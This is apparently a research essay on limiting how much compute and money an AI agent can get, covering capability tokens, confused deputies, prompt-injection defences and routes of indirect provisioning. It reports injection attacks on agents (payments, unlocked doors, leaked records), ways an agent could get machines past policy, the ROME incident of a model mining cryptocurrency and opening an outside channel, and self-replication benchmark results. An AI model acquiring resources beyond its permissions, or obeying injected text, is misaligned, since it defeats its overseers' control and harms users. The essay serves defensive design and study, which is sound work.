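Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced one such design, called macaroons, in 2014. A macaroon is a token with a list of restrictions, and anyone who holds it can add another restriction but not remove one. The service that issues it has a secret key *k*. It uses a function *H* that combines a key and a text into a code from which nobody can feasibly work out the key. Starting with an identifier and adding restrictions *r*₁ and *r*₂ gives

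*s*₀ = *H*(*k*, identifier)
*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *r*₁)
*s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, *r*₂)

The token contains the identifier, the restrictions and only the last code. Suppose the laboratory has a token for launching machines. It adds "g-small only" and "today only" and gives the agent the resulting token, which contains *s*₂. To remove "today only", the agent would need *s*₁, which it can't calculate from *s*₂. The agent can add a third restriction by using *s*₂ as the key, and then give the narrower token to a helper. When a request arrives, the service repeats the calculation from *k* and checks that the restrictions hold. Later designs, such as Biscuit, use public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without knowing the secret that produced it.

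Narrowing limits what each token allows, but unlike Untyped memory, it doesn't limit quantity. A token is a string that anyone can copy. If a token permits one launch and the agent gives copies to five helpers, the service will allow five launches unless it counts them.

### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies signed tokens to AI agents' tools. It mainly addresses indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

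When the model proposes a tool call, it must also state a purpose. A policy engine outside the model then checks seven things:

- the agent isn't suspended;
- the tool is in the catalogue;
- sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, don't come solely from untrusted content;
- the policy allows the tool for the stated purpose;
- the agent's trust score is high enough;
- it already holds any other tokens that the policy requires;
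- the new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination.

If every check passes, the engine signs a token for that agent, session, action, resource and purpose, with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. In the example bank policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and permits one call. A separate gateway checks the token, including how many calls remain, before forwarding the request to the tool.

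An agent may pass authority to a helper in the same session. The helper's token must cover the same action and resource as the agent's, allow no more calls, expire no later, and allow fewer further transfers. Each token is tied to a particular agent and session, so an unrelated agent can't use a copy.

Each refusal also multiplies the agent's trust score by 0.7. Three in a row reduce the default score of 0.8 to 0.27, and the system then revokes all of the agent's tokens and suspends it. An agent looking for a gap in the rules can therefore fail only a few times in a row.

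Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on two collections of simulated attacks, AgentDojo with 949 attacked tasks and InjecAgent with 1,054. They ran each test with and without AgentCap on two OpenAI models. They also measured how many tasks the agents completed when not under attack.

| Test and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
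|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Some of the remaining attacks only tried to make the model write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others exploited arguments the policy didn't protect or sources it hadn't marked as untrusted. In separate scenarios, the system blocked all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. The checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

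These results are encouraging for defending against prompt injection, with some reservations. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies themselves after reading the tools' specifications and the task descriptions, although they finalized the policies before running the tests. They ran each test once, and the attacks weren't designed to defeat AgentCap.

The evidence is weaker for an agent that tries to acquire resources for itself. None of the seven checks counts the tokens already issued. If the laboratory's policy allowed g-small launches with one call per token, the agent could keep asking for new tokens and launch far more than four machines. The delegation rule compares each helper's token with its parent's but doesn't add up the helpers' calls. By itself, it would let an agent with four calls give four to each of two helpers. KeyKOS's space banks prevent this by counting everything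 against the larger bank. The laboratory would have to add a similar running total to AgentCap.

### Objections to capabilities

A capability can be revoked after a program receives it, contrary to a common complaint. Miller and colleagues show how, using a construction that Redell described in 1974. Alice gives Bob a reference to a forwarder, a small program that passes his messages on to Carol, instead of a direct reference to Carol. Alice can switch the forwarder off, which makes Bob's reference useless, along with any copies he has given to others. This works only if Alice set up the forwarder beforehand. On seL4 she doesn't need one, because the kernel records which capabilities derive from which and can remove all the descendants at once. In either case, revocation stops future use but doesn't undo what has already happened. The laboratory can cut off the agent's launcher, but someone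 still has to shut down the machines it started.

Critics also worried that programs would pass capabilities to others that shouldn't have them. In 1984, Boebert described a system with a secret level and a public level. Alice, at the public level, has a capability to write to a public file, and she stores that capability in the file. Bob, at the secret level, may read public files, so he gets the capability and uses it to copy secrets into the public file. Miller and colleagues accept the argument for systems in which capabilities can travel wherever data can. But KeyKOS, and later systems such as EROS, handle capabilities separately from data. If Bob may read only data from the public level, he can't get the capability.

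That reply doesn't help with macaroons, because they are data and an agent could paste one into an email. Tying each token to an agent and session, as AgentCap does, makes a stolen copy useless to anyone who can't impersonate that agent.

It can also be hard to see who has access to what. An access control list shows everyone who may use a file, while capabilities to the file may be scattered among many programs. But Miller and colleagues point out that the list names only accounts, so it doesn't distinguish between programs running under the same account. AWS's lists are also hard to read, so Barnett and colleagues needed a solver to combine them. The seL4 kernel stores every capability, so a complete inventory is possible in principle. Nobody can make such an inventory of macaroons, because a copy leaves no trace until someone uses it.

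The most practical objection is that cloud services aren't built this way. AWS checks identities, and customers can't replace that system. Even on a single machine, seL4 is hard to adopt. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes" because it comes without a file system, networking or drivers, although newer systems built on it, such as LionsOS, supply many of these. A company called Neutrality is building a cloud hosting platform on seL4 and intends to provide a mathematical proof that the platform isolates customers' workloads from each other.

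Until such platforms are common, the laboratory can combine the two approaches. It can run the agent's code in an isolated compartment with a fixed amount of memory and no network connection. As in the gateway arrangement, only the launch tool has permission to launch machines, and the agent can reach the cloud only through a channel to that tool. The seL4 theorems then limit the agent's local memory and prevent the agent from obtaining capabilities held by other components. They don't limit how many cloud machines the launch tool starts at the agent's request. That number depends on the tool's code and its AWS permissions.

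## What happens when another program acts for the agent?

The limits described so far apply to requests the agent makes itself. If a program with broader permissions makes a request on the agent's behalf, AWS checks that program's permissions, not the agent's limit. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy if it uses its own authority for a requester that lacks it.

### The compiler and the billing file

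*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident that had happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded, in a file called STAT, which language features people used. Tymshare kept the compiler and STAT in a directory called SYSX and gave the compiler a licence to write files there.

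SYSX also contained BILL, the file of billing information. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler requested write access to BILL from the operating system. The system allowed this because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Each rule made sense. The user had no right to write to BILL, the compiler needed to write in SYSX, and users needed to choose where their output went. Hardy also shows why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler can't reject every file in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. If it rejects BILL by name, somebody has to update it for each new sensitive file. The code that wrote the output had been correct until Tymshare added the licence, which made it wrong even though nobody had changed it.

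A proof about the user's permissions would not have helped. Suppose a solver had shown that the system refuses every request from this user to write to BILL. That would have been true before, during and after the accident, because the damaging request came from the compiler. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the situation using *R*, the set of permitted pairs of program or user and resource:

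(requester, target) ∉ *R*, but (deputy, target) ∈ *R*

The laboratory's proof shows that AWS refuses its research agent a g-medium, but doesn't establish the same for every program that accepts requests from the agent.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare first added a command for "switching hats", so that the compiler could open the output file with only the user's authority. But some programs needed more than two sources of authority, and other resources besides files needed protection.

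### A service that acts for the wrong customer

AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes a cloud version. Suppose the laboratory hires a company to monitor its cloud spending. The laboratory creates a role that the company may take on and tells the company the role's name. Such names aren't secret, so another customer of the company learns or guesses the name and presents the role as its own. The company then uses the laboratory's role while working for the other customer.

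An external identifier prevents this. The company assigns each customer a different one, for example 12345 to the laboratory and 67890 to the other customer. The laboratory adds a condition to its role so that the company can take it on only with a request containing 12345. When the company works for the other customer, it sends 67890, so AWS refuses to let it take on the laboratory's role. The company has to choose the identifiers itself, because otherwise the other customer could choose 12345. NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019) describes the identifier's purpose as letting the company show the role's owner which customer it is working for.

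AWS's own services act as deputies too. CloudTrail, which records activity in an account, writes its logs to a storage bucket. If the bucket's policy lets CloudTrail write without conditions, anyone who knows the bucket's name can have CloudTrail write to it from another account. To prevent this, AWS services identify the account, organisation and resource they are acting for, and the bucket's policy can check those values. AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention* applies the same check to Auto Scaling, a service that starts and stops machines. In its example, Auto Scaling can take on a role only when acting for one named group of machines in one account.

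Because these conditions are part of the policy, a solver can prove that AWS refuses requests from any other source. But the conditions identify an account or a resource, not who configured it. If the research agent and the build service share an account, a test of the account number can't tell them apart. And if the agent can edit the named group of machines, its changes also pass the more specific test.

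AWS can also verify only that a request contains 12345, and not that the laboratory's work prompted it. For that, someone has to show that the company's software identifies each customer correctly and always sends that customer's identifier. More generally, the property to prove about a deputy is this:

every action it takes for a requester is one that the requester may take, or one of the deputy's own fixed duties

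Writing to STAT is a fixed duty of the compiler, but writing debugging output to BILL is neither a fixed duty nor something the user is permitted to do. A proof of this kind is feasible for a small conventional program. For example, the laboratory could prove that the build service's code never takes a machine type from the job the agent submits.

### When the deputy is a language model

An agent is itself a deputy whenever it reads text from outsiders, because an indirect prompt injection in that text can make it use its permissions for the attacker. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker's request then arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit call, and that a probabilistic model determines how the agent responds.

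This makes the property above very hard to prove. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy. A developer also cannot forbid the agent to act on what it reads, because a tool's documentation is also text that tells the agent what to do. An agent summarising a bug report might reasonably follow a link to a second report and summarise both. Whether such a change of plan is harmful depends on where the instruction came from and how much the plan changes.

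Developers therefore need a check outside the model, and common software often lacks one. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three restrict which tools an agent can call, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorised. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain carried out a call that changed the shop's payout account to an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic's checker, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account wasn't on a list the shop's operator had written.

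In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic reports that attacks disguised as part of the task led the 12 cheaper models to attempt an unauthorised action 60% of the time on average, and the 15 flagship models 19% of the time. ScopeGate also caps the amount of each payment. An early version let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", because that special value is never greater than the cap.

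An agent can also be the requester. *Authorization Architectures* describes an agent that a user has asked to summarise invoices. One invoice contains text requesting a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the bank's software makes the payment.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a similar attack on a system in which agents broadcast messages to each other. A search agent from an outside developer asked for help unlocking the front door, and the agent in charge of the locks unlocked it. Even without an outsider involved, the research agent could likewise ask an operations agent, which is allowed to launch any machine, to start a g-medium for it.

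### Sending the authority with the request

Hardy's solution was to give the compiler a capability to STAT and have each user supply a capability to the output file. A user who can't write to BILL has no capability to BILL to supply. The compiler uses one capability for statistics and the other for debugging output, so it can't confuse them.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that hand work to other agents. Each agent receives a grant that lists a purpose, the kinds of data it may handle, the operations it may perform, where it may send data, and how many further times it may delegate. An agent can pass on only a grant that is no broader in any of these respects and allows fewer further delegations. Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it. A monitor outside the models checks each action.

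In their example, a user wants a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent asks a second agent to format it. The contract contains a malicious instruction to send certain terms to an outside address. The second agent's grant lists only the reply to the user as a destination, so the monitor blocks the transfer. Two small open models attempted the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 trials, and the monitor blocked every attempt.

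The results depended heavily on the first grant, which ordinary software derives from the user's task. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside address to it, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

This design provably limits resource acquisition. No grant can exceed the one it came from, so no chain of agents, however long, can launch a type of machine that the first grant didn't include. But the proof requires that every agent in the chain has no permissions except the grant it received. Hardy's compiler also had a capability of its own, which was safe because its code fixed when to use it. A language model decides which capability to use as it runs. If the operations agent receives a g-small grant from the research agent but also has its own right to launch any machine, it may use that right when it should use the grant.

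AgentCap, the token system described earlier, leaves the same gap. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao note that a message between agents transfers no authority, but the agent that receives it can still act with its own tokens. The laboratory could close the gap by starting a new operations agent for each request and giving it only the requester's grant. The grants in DelegateGuard also don't state a quantity, so the proof covers which machines the agents can launch but not how many.

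### Allowing only what both may do

A second remedy is to check the requester's permissions as well as the deputy's:

permitted = requester's permissions ∩ deputy's permissions

If the build service followed this rule, it could run the research agent's jobs only on a g-small. However many programs pass the request along, the result can't exceed what the agent may do itself, so the laboratory's existing proof about the agent would cover them all. Every one of those programs would have to pass on the original requester's identity, and something other than a language model would have to do the checking.

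People often use a deputy because it can do things they can't. Under a strict version of the rule, Hardy's compiler couldn't write its statistics, because its users had no right to write to STAT. Each exception for such duties needs its own proof. AWS says some of its services also test the user's access, but in general a resource that trusts a service checks only the service.

Ji and colleagues use a coarser form of this idea in SEAgent. Its access control is mandatory, which means that its rules apply to every agent and no agent can change them. SEAgent records in a graph which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another during a task. People, with help from a language model, label each agent as trusted or unverified and each tool by how sensitive it is. One rule blocks any tool above low sensitivity if an unverified agent is anywhere on the path to it. In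 their example, the lock stays shut because the path starts at the search agent, which is unverified.

SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.1% to zero on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated attacks also used to test AgentCap. There is less evidence that it protects against confused deputies. Ji and colleagues knew of no large test of that problem, so they demonstrated the protection on the lock case.

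They measured the effect on ordinary work with API-Bank, a set of tasks that use tools. The figures are the share of tool calls that were correct:

| Test | Tools per task | Without SEAgent | With SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one request | 1 | 70.3% | 74.7% |
| | 2 | 79.3% | 71.3% |
| | 3 or more | 63.4% | 67.9% |
| Original conversations, using SEAgent's memory | 1 | 75.8% | 77.8% |
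| | 2 | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| | 3 or more | 66.7% | 77.8% |

The protection reduces task completion only slightly in most rows, but the fall to 50% suggests that it affects some tasks badly. In tests with several agents, SEAgent completed more tasks than an unprotected system, but those tests ran without the labels and rules, so they don't show how the protection affects task completion.

SEAgent is less suitable as a limit on acquisition. It allows any action that no rule matches, so one missing rule leaves a gap. Its threat model also assumes that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them to. If the laboratory labelled its research agent "unverified" as a precaution, the standard rule would also block the g-small launches the agent is permitted to make, unless launching counted as low sensitivity. The laboratory could write a more precise rule, because SEAgent's rules can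 test a tool's arguments.

### Tracking where each argument came from

The third remedy tracks data through the agent and checks its origin before a tool uses it. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One language model receives the user's request but none of the outside text, and writes a short program to carry out the task. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values such as an email address from the outside text. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, those labels are checked against rules written by the developer.

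Outside text can therefore change a value or determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step. An instruction on a web page to launch ten machines has no effect if the program has no step that launches machines.

Text injected by an attacker can still change what an existing step does. Ji and colleagues tested a home assistant whose owner asked it to give a daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL planned the right steps, but an attacker had added text to the message, and CaMeL's second model extracted the attacker's ID instead of the daughter's. A rule could refuse any ID that came from a message, but it would also refuse the daughter's.

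Rules of this kind can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its rules switched on, about half as many as without them. The paper's own system, Randori, completed roughly twice as many as CaMeL with rules on and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. It also has a proof of noninterference, meaning that data of one kind can't influence results that should be independent of it. The researchers also found unexpected behaviour in how CaMeL's interpreter passes labels from one value to another, a kind of flaw that their proof rules out in their own interpreter. Randori's results suggest that the reduction in completed tasks seen in 2025 was due at least partly to CaMeL's design rather than to the use of such rules.

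CaMeL's guarantee also does not extend to groups of agents working together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL without additional rules. A user asked the first agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The second fetched the records from a database, where an attacker had hidden an instruction. The first agent treated the records as untrusted but included the summary in its message to the third. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it followed the hidden instruction and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

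Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, moves the check to the last moment before a tool acts. The system, CXI, asks three things about each proposed action:

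- Did every important value, such as the tool or the target, come from a source with authority over that value?
- If the action contains code or commands, has a trusted checker approved their exact effect?
- Is there an unused permit for this particular action?

An error log may supply, for example, the name of a file to repair once a checker has confirmed that the name is valid, but it can't select the tool or mark the change as approved. Each permit also works only once, which limits acquisition because text in a log can't make the agent repeat a launch.

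Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 programming tasks. No unauthorised action got through, and the agents completed 231 tasks (58%) safely. Of the rest, 73 failed because the system couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because no checker had authorised the proposed change, and 35 because the authorised change didn't solve the task. The checks most clearly caused the 61 authorisation failures, although CXI's strict format may also have caused some of the parsing failures. On AgentDojo, agents safely completed 199 of 720 tasks, but that total combines six defences, so it is weak evidence about CXI alone.

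By itself, tracking origins limits who can steer an agent but not how much the agent can acquire. CaMeL trusts the model that writes the program. If that model writes a program that launches forty machines without any attacker involved, every value in the program still has a trusted origin. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this trust in the initial request as one of CaMeL's main gaps.

CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, partly fills this gap. Before any tool runs, it converts the program into a set of states and uses a model checker to test rules about the order of steps. In one example, the program must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. The laboratory could require approval before every launch, and the check would apply whether an attacker or the model itself had caused the launch. If a program breaks a rule, the model receives an example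 of the violation and can try again.

### A request that the deputy may properly grant

The build service may need a large machine to compile the software it receives. Suppose the research agent submits a package whose build script also runs the agent's experiment. None of the three remedies would block the request, because the agent sent it openly, no outsider influenced it, and launching a machine for a build is one of the service's fixed duties.

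Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a limit on any monitor that checks only who is acting, for what purpose, with which operation, kind of data and destination, and whether the grant is still active. If such a monitor permits a harmless action, it must also permit a harmful one that matches in all those respects, because it doesn't check the content or the amount. Their theorem concerns data leaks, but the reasoning applies equally to machines. The monitor can't distinguish a real build from an experiment disguised as one, or the first build of the day from the thousandth.

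In tests, DelegateGuard stopped 23 of 26 attacks by agents that mostly stayed within their granted permissions. The other three put secret information into a public code review, where the agent was supposed to post comments. A monitor that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks. An experiment disguised as a build is probably harder to recognise than a known piece of text, since many real builds run tests that use a lot of computing power.

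The laboratory can still prove a limit if it treats the deputy as hostile instead of trying to tell good requests from bad ones. It repeats the implication check with the build service as the principal. If the service's own role can launch only g-small, the agent can't get a g-medium through it, whatever the agent submits and whatever the service's code does. The same check has to cover every other program that acts on the agent's requests, including any pipeline that builds what a file describes. Restricting the build service this way would take large build machines away from other teams, so the laboratory would probably run a separate, smaller build service for the agent.

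## Can an agent obtain resources without permission to create them?

Indirect provisioning means obtaining resources without holding the permission that creates them. Restricting a separate build service to g-small keeps large machines from the agent, but only because the laboratory knows that the agent can send jobs to the service. Machines, money and accounts can also reach an agent without any request that the laboratory thought to check. Indirect provisioning has four main routes.

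| Route | Example for the research agent | Can a proof about access policies cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A service creates machines in response to ordinary activity | It edits a file that a deployment pipeline reads | Yes, if the proof includes the service |
| The agent puts existing capacity to another use | It mines cryptocurrency on its approved machines | Only the amount of capacity, not its use |
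| A supplier outside the policy's reach provides the resource | It opens a free account with another provider | No |
| The agent earns money through permitted work | It publishes software and collects donations | No |

### Services that launch machines by themselves

A scaling group is a set of similar machines that grows when the existing ones are busy. A job queue can start machines when work is waiting, and a deployment pipeline can create whatever a file describes. In each case, the agent supplies only the load, the job or the file, and the service makes the launch request.

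According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling identity-based policy examples*, a user who sets up a scaling group from a template, which is a stored description of a machine, needs their own permission to launch machines. But Auto Scaling then runs the group through its own default role. If a colleague has already set up a group and the agent may run jobs on it, the agent can make the group grow by keeping its machines busy.

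An organisation-wide limit may not help, because AWS exempts service-linked roles from service control policies. AWS services use these roles to act for a customer, and Auto Scaling uses one by default. A policy that denies all launches except g-small therefore wouldn't stop a scaling group from adding a g-large.

These policies can block some other managed services, which causes trouble for customers who rely on them. AWS's *How do I allow EKS Auto Mode, ECS Managed Instances, and Lambda* shows how to write a policy that blocks direct launches by users but lets three such services start machines. That is sensible for most companies, but an agent could still obtain machines through those services. To limit this, the laboratory would have to fix the machine type and maximum size of every group the agent can use, and prove that the agent can't edit those settings.

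### A pipeline that builds what a file describes

Suppose the research agent's project has a file that lists its machines, one type per line. The agent may edit the file but has no permission to launch anything. After each edit, a pipeline reads the file and launches any listed machine that isn't already running. Other projects use the same pipeline, so the pipeline's role is allowed to launch every type that starts with "g-".

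The laboratory runs the implication check on the agent's role, and the check succeeds because the agent can't launch anything itself. The agent then changes a line from "g-small" to "g-large". AWS allows both the edit and the pipeline's subsequent request for a g-large.

AWS encourages arrangements of this kind. Its *Configuring least-privilege permissions to use CloudFormation* describes giving users no direct permission to create resources, so that they have to use CloudFormation, a service that builds resources from templates. This makes a company's set-up more uniform, but it gives anyone who controls a template some of the service's authority.

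AWS's *CloudFormation service role* warns that once a stack (a group of resources built from a template) has a service role, CloudFormation uses that role for every operation on the stack, whoever asks for it, and nobody can remove the role. A colleague who lets the agent update an old stack may not realise how much the stack's role can do. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes the same problem in software pipelines generally, which almost every contributor uses and which can reach assets that some contributors aren't cleared for.

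The limit works again if the laboratory includes the pipeline in its model. The model needs a variable *f* for the contents of the file, and two kinds of step:

- If AWS allows the agent to edit the file, *f* can become any text.
- For each type listed in *f*, the pipeline requests a launch, and AWS decides using the pipeline's role.

Nobody has to predict what the agent will write. Since *f* can be anything, the agent can cause a launch of any type that the pipeline may launch:

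launches the agent can cause = launches(agent) ∪ launches(pipeline)

The laboratory also runs the implication check on the pipeline's role. The solver returns "g-medium", which shows that the limit doesn't hold. With more services, the union has to include every service that acts on something the agent can write, directly or through another service.

As with the build service, the simplest fix is to give the agent a separate pipeline whose role may launch only g-small. The check then passes for every possible file.

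If the laboratory has to share the pipeline, it can test the file first. *Understanding Everything as Code* (2025) describes infrastructure pipelines that compare a configuration with an organisation's rules before they create anything. If *V* is the set of types that this test accepts, the pipeline's contribution shrinks to *V* ∩ launches(pipeline). The agent must not be able to edit the test, as it could if the rules were in the same folder as the file.

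Another option is to create the CloudFormation stack without a service role. AWS's *Forward access sessions (FAS) requests and permission evaluation* explains that the caller then needs permission for the resources involved. The laboratory's original proof about the agent therefore applies, but only if the agent calls CloudFormation itself. If a pipeline makes the call, the pipeline needs those permissions instead of the agent.

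The difficult part is finding all the services. Hu and Khurshid's delegation templates help with AWS's own operations, but they wouldn't include a script a colleague wrote to read a spreadsheet every night and start machines. Working backwards is probably easier. The laboratory can use a solver to find every role that is allowed to launch a machine, including the service-linked ones, but someone then has to determine correctly what each role reads.

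### ROME and the diverted processors

An agent can also divert machines it already has to other uses. ROME did this when it mined cryptocurrency while a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training it as a coding agent. ROME was not a very large model, with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*.

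The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that the incident happened during reinforcement learning, in which ROME attempted tasks with tools in a closed environment and the training process adjusted the model according to its results. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations coming from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach resources on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

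The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes when ROME was calling tools and running code. They found in the logs that the model had started the calls that led to the traffic.

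ROME diverted graphics processors from its training to cryptocurrency mining. In one instance it also opened a channel from its Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside computer, which could have given someone remote access to that machine. Neither action was requested in the prompts or needed for the tasks.

The firewall alerts match the training logs, which is good evidence that the model's actions caused the traffic. Why it took those actions is less clear. *Let It Flow* calls them side effects of tool use under reinforcement learning, but its account includes no experiment that tests this explanation. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* suggests that ROME's training data may have included material about automated mining. The paper's account also omits the number of processors, the duration of the mining and any earnings. Axios' *This AI agent freed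 itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team tightened ROME's restrictions and changed its training, and that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to questions.

A limit on creating machines would not have applied to ROME, because it didn't create any. The research agent could likewise divert its four g-small machines to mining. A launch request contains the machine's type but not the purpose of the code that will run on it, and AWS's engine doesn't examine the code afterwards. The proof does limit which machines the agent can divert, because it shows that the agent can't get a g-large.

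Network rules might have prevented the outside connections. *Let It Flow* says the training system could restrict each environment's network access, but the account of the incident doesn't explain whether those restrictions were active or, if they were, how the traffic got past them.

### Suppliers that the policy doesn't reach

The laboratory's AWS policies don't apply to an account that the agent opens with another cloud provider. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a task that is allowed one active worker, where the agent signs up under four names and gets four free workers. A spending limit wouldn't prevent this because the price is zero. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) describes a software executive who asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer and found that it had also signed him up for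 cloud services he never requested. This is only an anecdote, but an agent with no wish to acquire resources might do the same in good faith if it thought a new service would help with the task.

An agent could also obtain resources by using keys and passwords that people leave in public places. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that human attackers stole a key belonging to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and used $600,000 worth of AI services in the weeks before anyone noticed. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes underground markets for such credentials and victims with fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. An agent with a stolen key would get the same access as a human thief.

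An agent could also pay or persuade a person to supply what it lacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which an agent created false identities and pressed a real software maintainer to approve its code, but the maintainer refused.

### How good are agents at obtaining compute and money?

AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, measures skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Its tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining compute and money, and worse at installing themselves on new machines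 and staying there. All of the tasks were simplified, so AISI warned that models that passed them wouldn't necessarily succeed in the real world.

RepliBench tested each skill separately. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, measured whether a model could take over a weakly defended test machine and get a working copy of an AI model running on it:

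| Model | Release | Successful runs, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

Each test machine had one easy flaw and no other defences, and the researchers told the models to attack. The Claude and GPT models also copied a smaller, openly available model instead of themselves. So the figures don't show how often a model would succeed against a well-run company, or whether it would try. But RepliBench found in 2025 that models were weak at installing a model on new machines, and within a year one model could do this most of the time under easy conditions. Newer models have since replaced all five, and OpenAI's agents have broken into a real company, Hugging Face, so the table probably understates what current agents can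 do.

These results matter to the laboratory because no provider receives a launch request. The machine already exists and belongs to someone else, so launch policies and payment limits have nothing to block.

### Income from permitted work

An agent that earns money can buy what its policies don't let it create. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, study agents that pay for their own operation. Such an agent breaks even when

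expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + cloud services + transaction fees + failed attempts

over some period, such as a week.

One g-small at $30 an hour costs $5,040 a week, which would be hard for an agent to earn. But Qu and colleagues cite a much cheaper system that reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. They also cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in one week. That would cover the cheaper system if the income continued and other costs were small. They also cite a 2.5% success rate on complete freelance projects, but that result dates from 2025 and is weak evidence about current models.

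In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) describe a program they built that rents servers without using a language model. Each copy runs on a rented server, shares freely licensed videos and holds its own Bitcoin. Every 12 hours, fixed rules determine whether it extends its lease or rents another server for a new copy. When a copy is about to run out of money, it sends what remains to another copy.

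The researchers tested the program on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a server marketplace. With €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, the program kept between 40 and 80 servers running over 510 days, during which it started 268 copies and lost 190. This shows that the purchasing needs very little intelligence, but not that anyone would pay for the service, because the researchers supplied the income.

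Suppose the laboratory lets the research agent publish software, and the agent adds a request for donations. Donors pay into an account outside AWS, and the agent later uses the money to rent a server. The laboratory could forbid calls to a payment tool, but that rule wouldn't apply to a payment from a stranger. To prove that the agent can't get money this way, the laboratory would need to model everyone who might read the agent's work and pay for it.

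### Checking a resource before the agent can use it

Some acquisitions go through the laboratory's own tools, and Zhu and Wang propose a way to prove limits on those. They observe that a correct purchase can still give an agent too much authority. In their example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated machine that can only read data. The price, order and delivery are all correct, but the machine comes with administrator credentials and access to outside networks.

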